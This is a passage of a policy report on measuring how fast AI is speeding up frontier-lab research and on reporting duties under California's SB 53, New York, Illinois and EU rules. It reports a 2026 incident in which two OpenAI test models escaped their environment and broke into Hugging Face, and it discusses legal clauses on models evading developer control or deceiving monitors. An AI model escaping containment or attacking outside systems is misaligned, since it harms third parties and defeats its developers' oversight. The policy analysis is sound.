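Another possible problem is that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.40 and 0.50. A switch to longer tokens could therefore have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the old trend look too flat. It can't explain the break, which came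 almost two years after GPT-4o.

The most serious limitation of loss is that it leaves out everything after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A reader with only the loss chart would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though reasoning models arrived in that time. The same omission would weaken a limit based on loss. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's objections, notes that labs would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has alignment problems of its own.

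The record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help a lot by separating the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods, but it would not show whether people or AI systems had found those methods.

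### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's figure, an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer from a 2021 to 2024 baseline, concerns the research process more directly. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad them. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

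Thomas Kwa's argument, which METR's *Notes* dates to 8 July 2026, tries to get from lines of code to research speed. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that coding and other work contribute equally to research:

research output = √(code × other work).

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's estimate is for researchers' work, and the lab's overall progress would rise by less because experiments also need compute.

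Code may not substitute well for the rest of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Kwa allowed for this with a more general formula, in which σ measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. The formula above is the case where σ = 1. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code implies for three values of σ if researchers divide their time sensibly.

| How well coding replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of research work |
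|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The answer hardly changes, because the eightfold figure constrains the other numbers. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time on it as it gets faster, so code output can rise eightfold only if AI speeds up coding enormously, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If coding is a good substitute, they will spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up will produce the same amount of code.

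The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.8. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 and taking the square root gives a speed-up of about 2.1. AI also makes it easier to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. If today's code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is barely useful, the real increase is about 2.7-fold and the speed-up is only 1.6.

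Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. The newer models are not much wordier than those of late 2025. His reply is less convincing on barely useful code than on wordiness, since such code could well grow as code gets easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks a figure below two is possible but unlikely.

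Kwa converts researchers' speed into the lab's pace using a rule in which pace rises with the 0.55 power of speed. A 2.8-fold speed-up for researchers then makes the lab's pace 1.8 times as fast, and a 1.6-fold speed-up makes it about 1.3 times as fast. The public figure is therefore compatible with anything from a modest acceleration to one close to Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic could narrow the range without revealing any research ideas, for example by publishing how staff divide their time, or by having reviewers judge how much of a sample of new code was worth writing.

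### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's public statements about its threshold changed quickly during 2026. In April, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the speed-up from AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August, its risk report stated that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By early November, in the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. These statements are informative even without data because the same company was describing its position against much the same standard each time, although a July revision to the threshold makes the comparison inexact.

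The August wording is the most interesting because outsiders later learned what Anthropic had written in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

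METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is 1.5% short of two, and nobody can measure research speed to within 1.5%. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was not false, because Anthropic's best estimate was below two and the company believed even that was probably too high. Anthropic also admitted publicly that it was less confident than before that it had not reached the threshold, as SiliconANGLE reported at the time. But the statement omitted how close the estimate was to two, which is what a government would most need to know. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fits a speed-up of 1.3 as well as one of 1.97, and those call for very different levels of urgency.

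On 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. After reading METR's separate assessment that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, Cotra went further and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

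Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, so the public waited twelve weeks to learn how close the private estimate had been. A phrase such as "not yet" in a risk report describes the lab's position on the date the report covers, and readers should assume the lab has moved closer to the threshold since then.

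## Reporting duties in California and other US law

Labs still choose most of what they disclose, but three US states now set a legal minimum. The first was California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says that the major labs had begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some companies' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. Lawmakers also wanted to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research", but the duties they created are more useful for following safety policies and serious accidents than research.

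### Who has to report

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past that threshold. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers face the heavier duties and the fines.

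The leading labs are well above both limits. Outsiders often can't tell whether the law applies to a company whose best model was trained with close to 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates of training compute can be very rough, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to disclose the actual figure.

A fixed compute limit also becomes a worse guide to a model's ability over time, because labs learn to get the same ability from less compute. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. One of its aims is to find definitions that outsiders can verify. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General make rules about the definitions. Under the final version, the department only makes recommendations, and the Legislature must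 make any changes.

Some dangerous uses of AI involve models far below the limit. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

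### What labs must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework, as the leading labs already did. The framework must describe how the developer sets and tests thresholds for dangerous abilities, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

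The developer must also follow its framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. This makes a lab's voluntary promise enforceable, although the lab still writes the promise and can change it.

When a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one, it must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date and the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

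SB 53 requires a lab to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Sharing a model with an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A model that stays inside a lab therefore never needs a transparency report, however capable it is. Anthropic disclosed its unreleased "Model 2" in its August risk report, but SB 53 did not itself require this. At most, the law could hold Anthropic to any promise in the company's framework to publish such reports.

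Labs may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The law probably permits wording like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" in August, because the statement matched the company's private estimate and a claim about research speed may not count as a claim about catastrophic risk.

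### What goes to Cal OES in confidence

The more sensitive information goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal that accepts reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risk from labs' internal use of their models. Members of the public can also report incidents.

Both kinds of report depend on the legal meaning of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

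- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information a model gives out if people could already get much the same information elsewhere.

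A critical safety incident is any one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

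A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

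Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The default is every three months, but a developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing. SB 53 doesn't define "reasonable" or list what an assessment must contain. A developer has to follow a framework that describes how it assesses internal use, so it can't easily skip the assessment, but it decides how thorough the assessment is.

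California's public-records law doesn't apply to any of these reports. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The clause allowing this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report will cover only incidents, so the public may never learn anything from the internal-use summaries. The public may not learn much about incidents either, because only a few companies are large frontier developers and Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

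Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. At their August 2026 revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $1 million about every five minutes. The fine alone is unlikely to change what a leading lab reports, though the publicity of a lawsuit might.

The table shows what each audience receives under SB 53. The federal government also gets information through its own agreements with the labs.

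| Information | The public | Cal OES | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Yes, with redactions | Public version | Public version |
| Critical safety incidents | Anonymised annual report to the Legislature, from 2027 | Within 15 days | Only if California passes a report on |
| Warnings of imminent danger, within 24 hours | No | If it is the appropriate authority | If a federal agency is the appropriate authority |
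| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No provision for sharing |
| Training compute | No | No | No |
| Pace of AI progress inside the lab | No | No | No |

### No measure of pace

SB 53 does not require labs to report how fast their models are improving or how much of their research is done by AI. A lab whose rate of progress doubled would have no incident to report, because progress can speed up without anyone being hurt or any model deceiving anyone.

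The internal-use summaries come closest to covering research speed. A lab that thinks faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe may say so in its summary, and Anthropic's framework already has a threshold for a doubling of the pace of research. But another lab could comply with a summary that covers cyberattacks and stolen weights and doesn't mention research speed.

Cal OES could still hear about an internal model before anyone else in government. In the earlier example, a lab gives staff a new model on 1 January, and federal testers first see it on 2 May. If the lab assesses its internal use promptly and reports quarterly, Cal OES could have a summary by the end of March. But the lab doesn't have to include test scores in the summary, compare the model with its predecessor or say what staff use it for.

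Three months is also a long gap at the current pace of AI progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly summaries.

Some state officials want to go beyond reporting. *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI policy leaders from California, Illinois and New York called in September for developers to agree on development timelines with policymakers, with independent checks on safety compliance. To enforce a timeline, officials would need to know how fast each lab was moving, but SB 53 doesn't give California that information.

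### The Hugging Face break-in

The first prominent test of the law came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Matias and Zhang blame insufficient safeguards around the test. They add that other developers then found similar incidents of their own, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

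OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. The state said the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

No deaths or injuries were reported, so the definitions of events involving model weights and loss of control did not apply. There was also no sign of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage required for a catastrophe.

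The deception clause is a closer fit because it has no minimum level of harm. But the deception must be directed at the developer's controls or monitoring and must show materially increased catastrophic risk, and the clause excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because a security test is meant to draw out attempts to get past barriers. A critic could answer that nobody designed this test to elicit an attack on another company. The state's reading is defensible, but whether an event like this must be reported shouldn't depend on such a fine distinction.

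SB 53's incident definitions apply to any frontier model, including unreleased ones like these, and the reporting form has a question about internal use. But most of the definitions require serious harm to have already happened. A break-in that injures nobody can be just as informative to anyone following AI progress, because it shows what the models can do and how well the lab controls them. On the state's reading, OpenAI could have kept the whole episode from Cal OES without breaking SB 53.

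### What Wiener and OpenAI asked for

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, objecting that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether systems were deployed in high-risk settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). He then convened the expert group whose report shaped SB 53. His objection to the earlier bill looks weaker after July, at least for reporting, because the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been deployed.

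OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

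That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, since it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It is still narrow, because a model that sabotaged its own lab's experiments would compromise no third party and would count only if it met the existing deception clause. OpenAI's proposal, as reported, also emphasizes monitoring, and lawmakers would have to make sure that the state receives the results.

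On 9 September Newsom signed two more California AI bills. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would create California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing.

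The new laws regulate auditors and don't widen the definition of a critical safety incident. On 30 September Newsom signed more AI bills. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presented them mainly as worker protections. The reporting gap probably remains, and in November Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

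### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act dates from December 2025. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement.

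When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. New York also gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline helps officials respond, but it doesn't apply to events outside the definition of an incident.

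Illinois's law differs more in substance because it requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year. Advocates had failed to get this requirement into the other two laws. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes these as audits of safety practices. If a lab's framework commits it to checking whether AI has doubled its pace of research, an auditor could ask to see the evidence, which would make the audit the best way under current state law for outsiders to check that pace. Its usefulness will depend on how much auditors can see and publish, and on whether the lab's framework mentions research speed at all.

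In *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. He has a point, since a legislature that had listed required tests in 2025 would have chosen several that are now saturated. But a law can require a lab to report its pace of progress without prescribing a test. It could ask each lab for its best estimate and the reasoning behind it, and the duty would stay current as measurement methods changed.

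Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states use financial regulators' existing platform to securely share the confidential safety reports they receive. More officials would have access to the reports, but the reports would contain no more information than they do now.

### Putting the law into practice

The fullest study of how to implement SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in November. In it, Ziosi and colleagues write that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules for a fast-changing technology, but that waiting for evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by generating evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the basis for them, and public bodies then check what the companies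 report.

So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on checking what they report. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the data behind a report, test a model or interview a lab's staff. Cal OES can ask for more detail if a lab sends a vague internal-use summary, but the law doesn't clearly require the lab to provide it. The law does protect employees who work on these risks if they report concerns.

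Ziosi and colleagues identify several early choices that will affect how well the system works, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for tracking progress. If California accepts a framework that describes internal use in general terms, the quarterly summaries based on it can be equally general, whereas requiring specific thresholds would at least let officials ask how close the lab is to each one.

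The study also recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The second recommendation goes beyond the statute. Research could speed up a great deal before it is fully automated, so the state would need to start collecting information early.

One of the study's contributors has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic. California can evidently recruit people who understand the subject, although the labs can too.

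*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the material that labs redact from published documents, not the logs of what an AI agent did. Without such logs, an investigator would have to rely on the developer's summary. The UK's AI Security Institute had them for its own July incident.

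### The federal duty that ended in 2025

At the federal level, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. These companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected model weights and the results of their safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of each. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

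Two of those requirements would be valuable now. Officials would learn about a model before it existed from reports of planned training, whereas developers publish SB 53's transparency reports when they release the model. The figures on computing clusters would replace some of the estimates Epoch AI makes from satellite images of cooling fans. Neither requirement would measure how much AI itself is contributing to research.

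Federal officials now depend mainly on voluntary agreements and information that states share, while Congress considers bills that would create new duties. Their access to state reports is uncertain because the federal government has been hostile to the laws that require them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the federal government as having actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. KPMG (2026) warned in August that some state AI laws could be challenged or preempted, meaning overridden by federal rules.

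SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets Cal OES accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. That standard need not require companies to report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports from companies even if the federal system worked well.

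## Reporting duties under the EU code of practice

European law requires labs to provide some of the information that California's SB 53 leaves out, including training compute and how labs use AI to develop AI. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and labs have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

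### A short law and a detailed code

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely. Their providers must test the models, secure them against theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties.

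The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains most of the reporting duties and covers only models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, and a company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for that chapter's duties. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Signatories don't get immunity, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the Act.

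A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack by their model, but its fixed deadlines don't bind non-signatories, which only have to avoid "undue delay".

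Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer is on the list. The code therefore covers most frontier labs.

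### Notifying the Commission

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. Providers can argue that a particular model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below it as having systemic risk.

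The guidelines expect labs to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so the notice should arrive near the beginning of training. A leading lab would gain little time by waiting until it passed the EU's threshold, because a 90-day run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, like the hypothetical one described earlier, would pass it on the third day.

Until 2025, US rules imposed a similar duty to report planned training. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

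### What the AI Office receives

A provider's technical documentation must include the compute, time and energy used in training. The code's transparency chapter provides a standard form for this documentation, as AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes. The AI Office receives these details only if it asks, and the information stays confidential. By asking, officials can get a figure for training compute, which Epoch AI sometimes can't estimate to within a factor of ten.

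A signatory must approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Much of the framework resembles those that labs already publish, but signatories must also forecast when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

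The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. It must explain why the lab considers the risks acceptable and include all the test results that bear on them, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe:

- how people have used the model and are likely to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models
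- the techniques the lab plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, including help from other AI
- how future versions and more advanced models may differ in ability and behaviour

The report should also cover any development that materially changes the risks. Samwald and colleagues give two examples that a lab would normally guard closely: a scaling law that suggests new ways to improve models, and an architecture that makes much better use of compute.

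These requirements come closer to covering the pace of AI research than anything in SB 53, but labs only have to provide descriptions, some of which need only be "high-level". A lab could comply by writing that its staff use the model for coding and experiments. The code would not clearly have obliged Anthropic to send the 1.97 that METR calculated from its private risk report. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, so signatories have to consider it. Whether the AI Office gets a number depends on whether the lab's framework has a measurable threshold for research speed.

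Labs must update a model report when something undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable, such as a material change in the model's abilities or use. For their most capable released models, they must also send an update at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process.

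The AI Office must keep all of this confidential. The public gets summaries of frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and labs can remove sensitive commercial information. A lab can also redact the model report it sends to the AI Office where national security law requires it. This exception could matter because American labs take part in classified US tests of their models' cyber abilities.

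The code also requires signatories to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards and any available reasoning traces. A lab normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those METR had for its review of Anthropic's August risk report, which Anthropic could have vetoed, but they apply only to models on the market.

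### Deadlines for serious incidents

The code sets four deadlines for a signatory's first report to the AI Office about a serious incident. Each runs from the day the lab learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
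| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A lab must report even if it only reasonably suspects its model was a cause. The first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the lab's response. The lab must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years. These reports are also confidential.

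Most of the European code's deadlines are shorter than SB 53's 15 days. The code is also better for tracking what AI can do, because it covers cyberattacks in which nobody is hurt. Its weakness is that it doesn't define how bad a breach must be to count as "serious", and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

### One model from training to release

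In the earlier example, a lab gives its staff a new model on 1 January and releases it on 1 June. Suppose the lab has signed the code, planned from the start to sell the model in the EU, and began the main training run on 1 September 2026. The model is the lab's first above the threshold. On 1 March, while only staff are using the model, the lab learns that the model has carried out a serious cyberattack on another company.

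| Latest date | What happens or falls due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | Notification that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | Commission; the model may later appear on a public list |
| 13 October 2026 | Lab approves its safety framework | Lab |
| 20 October 2026 | Unredacted framework | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| 1 January 2027 | Staff start using the model; no document due | Lab |
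| 6 March 2027 | First report on the cyberattack | AI Office |
| 3 April 2027 | Update, if the incident is still unresolved | AI Office |
| 1 June 2027 | Release; model report due and technical documentation ready | AI Office, which must ask for the documentation; the public may get a summary of the report |
| 1 June 2027 | Summary of training data | Public |
| 1 December 2027 | Six-month update of the model report | AI Office |
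| 1 June 2028 | Lab completes its yearly review of the framework | Lab; any changes go to the AI Office |

If the AI Office thinks the lab is acting in good faith, the lab can send the full model report up to 15 business days late, which means by 22 June. It must still send an interim version without delay, with its case for releasing the model and any changes in the wider risks. An established lab would already have a framework and would only send the AI Office updates to it.

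The Commission would hear about this model three and a half months before the lab's staff began using it, and probably before any other government. But the lab would not have to send test results to the AI Office until 1 June. By then, Cal OES could have had a summary of the internal risks for two months, and US testers could have had the model since 2 May.

### Models that never leave the lab

If the lab had kept the model for its own staff in California, it would never have had to submit a model report. Whether it would have had to submit anything else is disputed.

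The Commission reads the Act broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The code supports this reading, since it covers models that a signatory is developing or using as well as those it sells. Signatories also promise to continue development or use only if they find the risks acceptable. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

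The case against starts from the Act being product legislation, built on concepts such as placing something on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it this way to Soares and said that experts have reached no consensus on models still in testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who argue that this exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an agent escaping from a test.

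The Commission's reading is fairly strong for a model that a lab is training for sale in the EU, since a duty to notify officials during training would make little sense if the rules began at release. It is much weaker for a model that a lab uses only in the United States and never intends to release, because the Act covers foreign companies when they put models on the EU market. Anthropic's "Model 2" seems to be one. Anthropic signed the code, so it has arguably promised to assess the model anyway, but the Commission would find it harder to enforce a promise in a voluntary code than a legal duty.

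The AI Office could still learn about such models indirectly. Anthropic sells other models in the EU, and in its reports on those it must describe in general terms how its more advanced models may differ. If staff use a released model to help build an internal one, Anthropic should also disclose this in the released model's report. These disclosures would give officials grounds to ask further questions, but would not include test results.

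### Staff and technical help

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AISI was already testing frontier models in May 2024 with a similar number of technical researchers, so the unit is not hopelessly small.

Its staff could read everything the labs send. If six labs each released four major models a year, with reports as long as Anthropic's 186-page one from August, the staff would have about 4,500 pages a year to read, plus updates. Checking the contents is harder, because each lab chooses most of its own tests and how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance on them. An official who doubts a result has to run the test again. At METR's pace of one to two weeks per model, measuring a time horizon for each of the 24 models would take one team about half a year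 to a year.

Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A panel of independent scientists also advises the office, METR gives it technical assistance, and the Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office still needs more political backing, resources and expertise.

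It also has a whistleblower tool, which could do more than extra testers to reveal internal use. Employees who work on a lab's research can show that the lab's description of it is incomplete, which an outside test can't do.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), although a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model.

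The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At August's revenue rate, 3% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual turnover would be about $3.2 billion, compared with California's fines of up to $1 million per violation. The actual maximum would be lower because the Act uses the previous year's turnover and both companies are growing fast, but it would still be large enough to affect what a lab reports.

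The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 providers according to an Agence Europe report that Soares cites. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later told the scientific panel that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. As she described them, these requests did not cover how much AI was speeding up the labs' research.

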